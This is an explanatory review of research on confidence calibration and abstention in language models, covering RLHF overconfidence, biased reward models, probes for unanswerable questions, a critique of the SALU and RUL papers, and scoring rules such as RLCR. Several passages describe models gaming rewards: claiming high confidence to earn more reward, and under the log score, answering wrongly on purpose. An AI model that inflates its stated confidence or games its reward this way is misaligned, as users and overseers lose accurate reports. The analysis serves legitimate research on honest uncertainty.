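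Tian and colleagues explain why this might happen. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. A model that learns to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 70%. But if a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gives an average reward of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always choosing A gives 0.70. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes A's probability towards 100%, even though the evidence is no stronger. The KL penalty limits this shift.

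If this is the main cause, the information about uncertainty may survive in an exaggerated form. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by raising the temperature $T$, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities as it increases. Each probability $p_i$ becomes proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. With two options and $T = 2.5$, a probability of 97% becomes 80%, and the order of the options stays the same. Their RLHF models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, seemed very poorly calibrated at first, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

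Later work suggests that one temperature isn't always enough. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token, because RLHF can distort some predictions more than others. They report that this improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three tests. Temperature doesn't fix the wording of answers, either. When Zhou and colleagues set it to the maximum, models were still more likely to use phrases of certainty than hedges.

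Researchers have since found the same pattern with DPO. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares a base version of Mistral 7B with versions after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, grouping answers by meaning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the explanation above, because supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to match the frequencies in its examples, whereas DPO doesn't. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds the worst calibration after DPO and proposes further fine-tuning to repair it. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing the post-trained model's parameters.

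### Does asking the model work better?

Tian and colleagues tested five models that had been through RLHF. The table gives the ECE for agreement among ten samples, followed by the ECE for stated confidence when the model listed four guesses:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science exams) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 → 0.054 | 0.256 → 0.065 | 0.451 → 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.041 | 0.219 → 0.056 | 0.445 → 0.198 |
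| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.075 | 0.216 → 0.151 | 0.432 → 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.048 | 0.409 → 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.069 | 0.266 → 0.105 | 0.405 → 0.231 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every case but one. Much of the benefit came from considering alternatives. With a single guess, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA fell only to 0.350. Reasoning step by step before stating a confidence didn't help.

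Stated confidence did not always rank answers better than sampling did. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy as it answered more of the questions, starting with those it was most confident about. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's score on this measure fell from 0.865 with sampling to 0.816 with stated confidence, even though its ECE more than halved. All of these questions had answers, so the study covers errors of knowledge, not missing context. Tian and colleagues also didn't test stated confidence before RLHF, so their results don't show whether RLHF improved it or made it worse.

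### Why do reward models favour high confidence?

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models before and after preference training. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The supervised versions gave a range of ratings, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave ratings near 10.

To look for a cause, the researchers took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence rating to each response. Reward models consistently scored a response higher with a rating of 7 to 10 than with a rating of 0 to 3, even if it was a rejected response. PPO can therefore raise a model's score by making it claim more confidence, whatever the quality of its answers.

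Leng and colleagues note that ordinary preference data rarely include requests for a confidence rating. The reward models probably picked up this bias from other features of the data. Zhou and colleagues' figures show a related pattern in an open reward model. It gave phrases such as "I'm certain" an average score of 0.82, well above its average for hedges but below its average for plain statements, which don't mention confidence at all.

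Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair, with high ($h$) and low ($l$) ratings attached to the chosen response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. This teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. But a chosen response is only the better of two, and both may be wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping pairs with a large difference in score.

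The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

$$r = \hat r + w(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score for the response with its confidence rating removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 2 earns 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and +0.8 at 10%. This is a simple confidence-guided reward that uses the reward model's score in place of correctness. Because the reward is linear in $s$, a model maximises it by stating full confidence when the response's expected score is above the average and zero otherwise, so a rating of 70% is never the best choice, even when it is honest.

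These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B, with ECE first and AUROC second:

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.093 / 0.61 | 0.208 / 0.59 | 0.461 / 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 / 0.65 | 0.173 / 0.58 | 0.425 / 0.54 |
| PPO with requests for confidence, original reward model | 0.096 / 0.50 | 0.222 / 0.51 | 0.548 / 0.52 |
| PPO-M (same requests, retrained reward model) | 0.027 / 0.61 | 0.121 / 0.56 | 0.399 / 0.58 |
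| PPO-C | 0.032 / 0.59 | 0.046 / 0.58 | 0.349 / 0.49 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the reward model. With the original reward model, the model's stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that the bias does harm when training prompts ask for confidence.

Ordinary PPO, whose prompts didn't ask for confidence, lowered ECE for this model on four of the six tests, although the paper says calibration generally got worse. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 4.6 points while ECE fell by 3.5, so average confidence probably rose by only about a point. For Mistral 7B, the other model in the study, ECE rose slightly on five of the six tests.

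Both corrections made Llama's stated confidence better calibrated on all six tests, but they hardly improved its ability to pick out wrong answers. AUROC in the table was still between 0.49 and 0.61. This is a serious weakness for abstention, because lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't show which answers to withhold.

### Does any measure detect unanswerable questions?

Tomani and colleagues tested several measures on SelfAware's unanswerable questions and similar answerable ones. They used Llama 2 models before and after RLHF, without training them to abstain. The table shows AUROC before and after RLHF, for telling right answers from wrong ones and for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones:

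| Measure | TriviaQA: right or wrong | CoQA: right or wrong | SelfAware: answerable or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Number of hedge words | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.43 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

Hedge words such as "perhaps" help detect unanswerable questions but not wrong answers, while the measures that detect wrong answers fail to detect unanswerable questions. After RLHF, withholding replies with many hedge words would catch nearly half of the unanswerable questions but would also refuse 10% of the answerable ones.

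Entropy probably fails because it measures how consistent a model's replies are, and a model can respond consistently to a question that has no answer. Asked what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, a model may explain every time that he died before the iPhone existed, so the entropy is low. Entropy would also be low if a model drew the same wrong name from a passage every time. Tomani and colleagues' log-probability measure also adds up the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens instead of averaging them, which makes long replies look less certain.

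The result for hedge words is weaker because Wagner's classifier did better on SelfAware using only the wording of the questions. Questions about philosophy or the future naturally prompt words like "may", so counting those words could partly be a way of recognising the topic. CoQA supplies a passage with each question, but Tomani and colleagues used it only to test whether answers were right, so their study doesn't show that hedging would reveal a missing treaty name.

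Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which was sometimes the correct answer. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing the new option. Worked examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. These were base models, so RLHF wasn't responsible. A model can be good at identifying the most likely of several answers and still fail to detect that all of them are wrong.

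They had more success when they trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictions separated trivia questions the model usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.86. The predictions also rose when the researchers supplied a relevant source, although training had included only bare questions. This suggests that a model can take account of whether a text helps. A harder test would be a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer, like those in SQuAD 2.0.

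### Signs inside reasoning models

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tests five reasoning models on incomplete mathematics problems from SUM, with a prompt that allows "I don't know". On SUM's test set, R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems and fabricated an answer to 28%. On the other 55%, it was still reasoning when it reached the length limit, often after its reasoning had identified that something was missing. A low abstention rate on unanswerable problems therefore doesn't always mean a high fabrication rate.

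The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at several points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases that had run to the limit, the model correctly abstained at least once. It could also often explain what was missing. However, a model with many chances to abstain may do so once by luck, and the explanation prompt revealed that the problem was unanswerable.

They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and mostly exceeded 80% by the end. The edits that made the problems unanswerable may have left traces in the wording that the probe could detect, but wording alone wouldn't easily explain the steady rise.

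To use this signal, the researchers added a reminder not to invent missing information whenever the probe indicated an unanswerable problem. They compared it with a trigger based on token probabilities, which fired when the model gave "I don't know" as an intermediate answer with high confidence. The table shows how often each model correctly abstained on the unanswerable SUM problems:

| Model | No reminder | Token-probability trigger | Probe trigger |
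|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 37% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 31% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 64% | 75% |

With the probe, accuracy on answerable problems stayed within about 2.5 points of the original. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fabricated answers fell from 28% to 16%. The model's internal activations evidently contain more information about missing context than the token probabilities of its replies do. But the probe needed labeled training problems.

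### Training on log-probability alone

Asaria and colleagues fine-tuned six small instruction-tuned models without labels from people or an answer key to show which answers were right. They calculated the average log-probability of each answer a model gave, then trained that model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest scores and to repeat its own answers to the rest. The method uses imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, so they test gaps in knowledge.

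Before this training, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate fell from 44.5% to 16.4% after training. A version that learned to abstain on questions where the answer key marked the original model wrong had an error rate of 14.9%. The two versions' confidence intervals overlapped for all six models, so the study found no clear advantage to using the answer key, though with 700 test questions it could have missed a modest one.

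Both methods abstained often. The label-free Llama model answered only 38% of the questions. If the original model answered all of them, wrong answers fell from 44.5% of questions to about 6%, but correct answers also fell, from 55.5% to about 32%, so fewer than two errors were avoided for each correct answer lost. Asaria and colleagues report a ratio of about seven to one, presumably at a different cut-off.

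The method's main limit is that it misses confident errors. In the paper's own analysis, 36% of all items were wrong answers with scores too high for the method to flag, and on such questions it fine-tunes the model to repeat its wrong answer.

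## How does SALU combine confidence with human feedback, and does its evidence hold up?

SALU, short for Self-Aware LLM for Unanswerability, is a training method for assistants that answer questions from retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues (not the Lin who studied factual errors with Gao) proposed it in 2025 and tested it on Chinese-language questions. SALU applies RLHF to questions that the passages don't answer and adjusts the reward by a confidence score.

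SALU trains a single model to either answer or write a fixed abstention phrase. Many similar systems instead use one model to write an answer and a separate classifier to replace it with a refusal if the passages don't seem to contain the answer. SALU uses its confidence score only during training, so nothing checks the model's confidence when it responds.

### Supervised training on answers and a fixed phrase

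Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of example. If the passage contains the answer, the model learns to write that answer. If the passage does not, the model learns to write the abstention phrase, which is the same for every question. Both parts use the ordinary token-by-token loss, and SALU adds them together:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = w_{\text{QA}}L_{\text{QA}} + w_{\text{NA}}L_{\text{NA}}$$

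Here $L_{\text{QA}}$ is the loss on the answers, $L_{\text{NA}}$ is the loss on the abstention phrase, and the two weights set how much each counts. A larger $w_{\text{NA}}$ pushes the model harder to learn when to abstain.

The developers found that an even mix of answerable and unanswerable examples worked best. When they raised the share of unanswerable examples from 20% to 50%, overall accuracy (the share of questions the model answered correctly or rightly declined) rose from 0.855 to 0.908. At 70%, it fell to 0.900. The quality of answers to answerable questions declined slightly as the unanswerable share rose, from 0.845 to 0.820.

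A fixed phrase makes abstentions easy to count, because the system only has to look for an exact match. But users can't tell from the phrase what is missing. If the model declines in different words, the system treats its reply as an answer.

In SALU's published input formats, an answerable example consists of the question and a passage, while an unanswerable one also includes the earlier conversation. If the developers used these formats, the model could have learned to abstain whenever the input included a conversation, without comparing the question with the passage. The difference may only be a notation error, but nobody can check without the code.

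### What the reward model should reward

In the next stage, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices through the usual pairwise loss. The developers intend it to produce four outcomes:

| Question | Response | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Accurate answer | High positive |
| Answerable | Wrong, irrelevant or partly correct answer | Negative |
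| Unanswerable | The abstention phrase | High positive |
| Unanswerable | Fabricated answer | Strongly negative |

The pairwise loss can't guarantee these signs because it depends only on the difference between two scores. The developers would need to shift the scores afterwards or add a rule, but they don't describe doing either.

The list also leaves out abstaining on an answerable question. Suppose each good outcome earns one point, each bad one loses a point, and the model would get 90% of answerable questions right. If an unnecessary abstention also loses a point, the model should abstain when it estimates more than a 47% chance that the question is unanswerable. If an unnecessary abstention scores zero, that threshold drops to 29%, and the model will abstain on more questions it could have answered.

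A more basic problem is that the reward model may not receive the retrieved passages. Its input consists of the conversational context, the question and the response, while the language model's input lists the retrieved passages as a separate item. If "context" doesn't include them, the reward model can't determine whether "the Bald Eagle Protection Act" comes from the passage, or whether the passage names the treaty at all. It could only learn what kinds of question tend to be unanswerable.

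### The confidence adjustment

In the PPO stage, SALU adjusts the reward on unanswerable questions using the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the response's tokens. Higher confidence means a larger reward for a correct abstention and a larger penalty for a fabricated answer.

The developers describe this adjustment only in words. A simple formula that would behave in the same way, offered here purely as an illustration, is

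$$r = b\,(1 + c)$$

where $b$ is +1 for the abstention phrase and −1 for a fabricated answer, and $c$ is the average log-probability converted back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model fabricates two names for the 1937 whaling treaty. It writes "Bald Eagle Protection Act" with a confidence of 0.72, so the reward is −1 × (1 + 0.72) = −1.72. It writes "Whale Conservation Treaty" with a confidence of 0.30, so the reward is −1.30. Without the confidence adjustment, both would earn −1. An abstention with a confidence of 0.99 would earn +1.99.

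The adjustment depends on which questions are unanswerable. The model's confidence can't establish this, so the information presumably comes from the dataset's labels. A developer could use those labels to penalise every reply to an unanswerable question other than the fixed phrase, without asking anyone to compare responses. SALU's feedback therefore probably combines human preferences with the labels, and it isn't clear how much the preferences add on unanswerable questions.

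Even without the confidence term, PPO discourages confident fabrications more strongly than less confident ones, because it samples them more often. If the model writes one fabricated name 27% of the time and another 1% of the time, PPO penalises the first about 27 times as often. The confidence term adds to this existing effect, so its benefit could be small.

The larger penalty could still be justified, because a model that assigns a fabrication high probability will tend to repeat it. But token probabilities don't determine how confident the reply sounds, so both invented treaty names would look equally definite to a user.

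### Why confidence in a fixed phrase may mean little

The bonus for confident abstention also has a weakness. During supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the same abstention phrase repeatedly, so once it has written the first token, the probabilities of the rest are close to 1 whatever the question. Nearly all the information about its confidence is in the token where it starts to abstain instead of answering, and averaging over the whole phrase dilutes that information.

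Suppose the phrase has ten tokens, and each token after the first has a probability of 99.9%. The confidence score then depends on the first token as follows, with the reward taken from the illustrative formula:

| Probability of starting the phrase | Average log-probability | Confidence score | Reward for correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.006 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| 50% | −0.070 | 0.93 | 1.93 |
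| 10% | −0.231 | 0.79 | 1.79 |

A model that is evenly split between answering and abstaining gets a confidence score of 93%. Its reward is only about 3% lower than that of a model that almost always abstains, so the bonus would work much like a fixed increase in the reward for abstaining. A longer phrase would narrow the range further.

The score also isn't comparable with confidence in an answer, because an answer's tokens change from question to question. A score of 0.93 for the phrase and 0.72 for an invented name doesn't show that the model is more likely to abstain than to answer. In the second row of the table, the model starts to answer half the time.

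Developers could avoid the averaging problem by using the probability of the first token or of the whole phrase. But either probability would still measure how inclined the model is to abstain, which training is meant to change. A model that has learned to abstain too often would also be confident when it abstains wrongly.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that confidence in abstaining can be informative in reasoning models that had not gone through SALU's training on a fixed phrase. These models were less confident in abstaining when they fabricated an answer or kept reasoning without reaching one than when they abstained correctly. The researchers concluded that a model may recognise that a question is unanswerable without being confident enough to act on it. SALU's bonus would help if it increased that confidence only on unanswerable questions, but nobody has tested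 whether it does.

Confidence in a fabricated answer varies more, but it doesn't measure unanswerability either. In Wagner's study, it barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. SALU doesn't depend on this distinction because it uses labels in training and no confidence threshold afterwards. But the size of its penalty still reflects how sure the model is of a particular reply, not how clearly the passage lacks the answer.

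### How much did fabrication fall?

The developers measured the fabrication rates of four systems:

| System | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Model tuned on ordinary question answering | 88.7% |
| The same model with a separate classifier | 15.2% |
| SALU without RLHF | 8.9% |
| SALU with RLHF | 1.3% |

The first and last systems differ by 87.4 points, and 79.8 of those points came before RLHF. The first system had learned only to answer, so it is a very weak baseline. Most of the improvement comes from giving a model examples of abstention, as Goldberg would expect for questions that come with a text.

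RLHF removed about 85% of the remaining fabrications, but the developers don't report how the version without RLHF did on answerable questions. It's therefore unclear whether the final version fabricated less because it recognised missing information more reliably or because it abstained more often on all questions.

People also rated responses from 1 to 5. SALU scored 4.7 for avoiding fabrication, compared with 3.8 for the system with a classifier and 1.2 for the model tuned on ordinary question answering. These ratings again omit the version without RLHF, so they don't measure what that stage contributed.

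The developers say the confidence term played a key role, but they never ran the same RLHF stage without it, so its contribution is unmeasured. The drop from 8.9% to 1.3% could come from the preference data, the labels, the extra training or the confidence term.

The work would also be hard to repeat. The developers mention Baichuan and a Chinese variant of Llama 2 only as examples of the kind of model they used. They don't give the size of their dataset, C-IR_Answerability, or explain how they labelled it. Without the number of test questions, readers can't work out how much of any difference in the results might be due to chance.

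### Conflicts between SALU's own figures

The main results include recall, which the developers appear to calculate over unanswerable questions. If so, subtracting it from 100% gives the share of unanswerable questions that each system answered. These shares don't match the fabrication rates:

| System | Unanswerable questions answered, from recall | Reported fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model tuned on ordinary question answering | 29.0% | 88.7% |
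| The same model with a classifier | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| SALU with RLHF | 6.6% | 1.3% |

The exact-match rule counts differently worded refusals as answers, even though they contain no fabrication. If about 5% of SALU's replies were such refusals, that might explain its row. It can't explain the other two rows, because a system can't fabricate answers to more questions than it answers.

Recall may instead refer to answerable questions. If so, on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the reported precision and recall would imply that the ordinary model answered about 49% of the unanswerable ones, which is still far from 88.7%.

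The overall accuracy reported for that model, 0.736, is also too high. The developers describe their dataset as balanced. If half the questions are unanswerable and the model fabricates answers to 88.7% of them, it handles at most 11.3% of that half correctly. With a perfect score on the other half, its overall accuracy would be (100% + 11.3%) / 2, or about 0.56. Even if it answered every answerable question correctly, the model could reach 0.736 only if no more than 30% of the test questions were unanswerable.

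The developers' claim in their error analysis that SALU's remaining mistakes are mainly unnecessary abstentions, not fabrications, has a similar problem. If recall refers to unanswerable questions and the test is balanced, SALU's precision of 0.928 implies that it abstained on about 7% of answerable questions. It answered 6.6% of unanswerable questions, so the two kinds of mistake would be about equally common.

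The paper's text also disagrees with its table in two smaller ways. According to the text, raising the share of unanswerable examples above 50% slightly improved the detection of unanswerable questions, but in the table that score falls from 0.931 to 0.925. The text also describes the experiment as changing the weight in the loss, whereas the table lists shares of training examples. The 1.3% figure can't be taken at face value, since the same paper's main results point to a rate up to five times as high, but none of these problems proves that SALU doesn't work.

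### RUL, a similar method without the confidence term

Robinson and Rivera (2025), in *Contextual Candor*, describe a closely related method called Reinforced Unanswerability Learning (RUL). Like SALU, it starts with supervised examples of answers and refusals and then applies RLHF, but its reward doesn't include the model's confidence. Its refusals explain what is missing and may suggest how to rephrase the question, rather than repeating fixed wording.

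RUL adds a small classifier to the language model to estimate whether each sentence in the retrieved paragraphs helps answer the question. It combines these estimates into a score for each paragraph, and then for the whole list, using learned weights that make the most relevant parts count for more. The supervised stage trains the classifier and the model's response writing together. In the RLHF stage, the reward model scores refusals higher when they are clear, give a reason and offer a next step.

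The comparison models were a language model with only a prompt and the same model tuned on SQuAD 2.0:

| System | Answer quality (F1) | Refused unanswerable questions | Accuracy at judging whole lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.654 | 55.0% | 0.669 |
| Tuned on SQuAD 2.0 | 0.721 | 68.5% | 0.712 |
| RUL | 0.785 | 92.0% | 0.910 |

If every reply that wasn't a refusal contained a fabrication, RUL's fabrication rate was 8%, compared with 31.5% for the model tuned on SQuAD 2.0. People also rated RUL's refusals more helpful, at 4.6 out of 5 compared with 2.5.

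Robinson and Rivera test a version without RLHF, but they report only its accuracy at judging whole lists, which was 0.890. RLHF raised this accuracy by two points. Removing the learned weights lowered accuracy more, to 0.875. The study gives no refusal rates or human ratings for the version without RLHF, so it doesn't show whether RLHF reduced fabrication or made refusals more helpful. The supervised examples already included refusals with explanations.

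Even the two-point gain is hard to interpret. RUL's dataset extends a set of three-passage lists built from conversational search data in *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* (Lajewska and Balog, 2024). In that earlier test set, 4,035 of the 4,539 lists contain an answer, so a system that labels every list "answerable" scores 0.889. If RUL's test set has a similar balance, its version without RLHF did no better on this measure than a system that never abstains.

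Robinson and Rivera also credit RLHF with helping on questions where the passages contradict the premise and on questions that are ambiguous or off-topic. They base this on a comparison between RUL and the model tuned on SQuAD 2.0, but the two differ in much more than RLHF. RUL led by 28 points on contradictions, 18 on missing information and 17 on ambiguous questions, its smallest lead.

### The baseline figures come from an earlier study

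Several baseline results in the SALU and RUL papers match, to three decimal places, figures that Lajewska and Balog had already published. They had used English data to test ChatGPT and a classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018.

| Accuracy | In Lajewska and Balog | In the later papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.752 | BERT, sentences | SALU and RUL: BERT, sentences |
| 0.891 | BERT, whole lists | SALU and RUL: BERT, paragraphs |
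| 0.829 | BERT, whole lists, another way of combining scores | SALU and RUL: BERT, whole lists |
| 0.787 | ChatGPT, passages | RUL: prompted model, sentences |
| 0.839 | ChatGPT, whole lists, from passage judgements | RUL: prompted model, paragraphs |
| 0.669 | ChatGPT, whole lists, judged directly | RUL: prompted model, whole lists |

The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. SALU's developers present these figures as results on their own Chinese-language data. Robinson and Rivera give Llama 2 70B Chat and Mistral 7B, not ChatGPT, as examples of their prompted model. The simplest explanation is that both teams copied the numbers instead of measuring them again.

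Both later papers also mislabel a result from Lajewska and Balog. They list 0.891 as the BERT classifier's score on paragraphs, but that was its best score on whole lists, where always answering scores 0.889. On single passages, the classifier scored 0.634 or 0.589, depending on the method for combining sentence scores. So neither paper's paragraph-level comparison with BERT is valid. SALU's claimed improvement from 0.752 to 0.805 on single sentences is also unreliable, because the two figures probably come from different test sets.

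SALU and RUL contain the same mislabelling, which suggests that one paper drew on the other or that both relied on a common source. RUL's similar-looking results therefore can't serve as independent support for SALU.

### Has anyone checked the results?

Neither SALU nor RUL appears to have an independent replication, a public code release or a peer-reviewed version. Jha and colleagues cite the SALU paper, but their experiments used an answer key and fixed rewards for abstaining, without SALU's confidence term. Lajewska and Balog, by contrast, presented their work at a peer-reviewed conference and released their dataset and code.

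Researchers could run a simple replication by taking one open model through SALU's supervised stage, then training separate copies on the same preference data, with and without the confidence adjustment. Another copy could receive a fixed bonus for abstaining, equal to the average confidence bonus. If that copy did as well as the full method, the confidence score would add nothing beyond a larger reward. SQuAD 2.0 would be a hard enough test, and the results would need to include both fabrications and abstentions on answerable questions.

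## How can a reward make honest confidence the best policy?

SALU's confidence adjustment doesn't depend on whether the model's confidence is accurate. Under Leng's PPO-C correction, the model always maximizes its expected reward by reporting either complete confidence or none. If reporting 70% confidence is to be the best choice when an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the penalty for a wrong answer has to grow faster than the reported confidence.

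Proper scoring rules meet this condition. They score a stated probability so that the expected score is best when that probability is the true one. One example is the Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

### RLCR: correctness minus squared error

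In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train language models to state their confidence. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with the answer, and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A right answer therefore earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

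$$p(2q - q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise. An honest report is therefore the best one, and it earns $p^2$. Here are the rewards for an answer with a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
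| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

One might worry that the model would give up accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right, for example by writing nonsense and reporting 0%. The formula rules this out because $p^2$ rises with $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 when the model reports its confidence honestly, so it beats both the 30% answer and the nonsense. (CalibraRL, another recent method, applies a Brier penalty to a token probability instead of a stated number.)

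### What this reward teaches about unanswerable questions

If the passage doesn't name the whaling treaty and the answer key accepts no name, any name the model gives will be wrong. The model then does best by reporting 0% confidence, which earns a reward of 0 whether it answers "The Bald Eagle Protection Act" or "the passage doesn't give the name". RLCR therefore trains the model to attach a low number to a fabrication, but not to withhold it. The number warns users only if they see it alongside the answer.

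The incentive is slightly worse if the answer key contains an answer that the passage lacks. A guess with a 5% chance of matching the key earns 0.0025 on average, while an abstention never matches and earns at most 0, so the reward slightly favours guessing.

A developer can turn stated confidence into abstention by withholding any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Alternatively, if the training data label unanswerable questions, the answer key can count "the passage doesn't say" as the right answer to them. Suppose the model assigns an 80% chance that the passage lacks the name and a 15% chance that its best guess is right. Abstaining with 80% confidence would then earn 0.64, compared with about 0.02 for guessing with 15% confidence.

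RLCR's training data contained many questions with missing context but didn't label them as unanswerable. Damani and colleagues started from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each of 20,000 questions. A third of the questions kept both relevant paragraphs, a third kept one, and a third kept neither. Up to two-thirds of the questions therefore couldn't be answered from the context, but the answer key still held the original answers and the grader required an exact match. A model that remembered or guessed the answer got full credit. This setup usefully rewards low confidence when evidence is missing, but the grader marks abstention as a wrong answer.

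### How well did RLCR work?

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and, for comparison, with ordinary RLVR. They also tried two other ways of getting a confidence score for the RLVR model's answers: training a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict which were right, and averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and averaged over six tests from outside the training data:

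| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Other tests: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| RLVR, second model | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLVR, token probability | 63.0% / 0.36 / 0.72 | 53.9% / 0.42 / 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

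RLCR made stated confidence far more accurate while giving almost as many right answers. The RLVR model's stated confidence was 90–100% for nearly every answer, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, though, the RLVR model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, even though they were poorly calibrated. RLCR's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar tests, where its ranking was the best of the five. Even there, its confidence was off by 21 points on average, too much for a user to take "80% sure" literally.

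The HotpotQA test in the table supplied both relevant paragraphs with every question. The ECE of 0.03 therefore shows that the model could judge its answers when it had the evidence. The test didn't measure how far the model's confidence dropped when the evidence was missing.

The benefit evidently came much more from the reward than from asking the model to discuss its doubts. When the researchers gave the same instruction to the RLVR model, which had never practised this, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its ECE rose only to 0.09.

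Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 for RLCR and 0.26 for RLVR at nearly the same accuracy. Here the second model ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. First fine-tuning the RLCR model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis raised its AUROC to match, but reduced accuracy on non-mathematical tests from 50.9% to 43.8%. The fine-tuned model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer box. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this recovered most of the lost accuracy.

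Damani and colleagues also report that their model is better calibrated than one trained with half a point for abstaining. But to get a confidence score from that other model, they told it never to abstain. The comparison is a fair test of calibration, but it leaves out abstention, which the half-point reward was designed to teach.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Not every proper scoring rule combines safely with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Honesty is again the best policy for any given answer, but the expected reward, including one point for being right, becomes

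$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Under this formula, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, honestly reported at 30% confidence, earns −0.31 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, reported at 0% confidence, earns 0. The model therefore earns more by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

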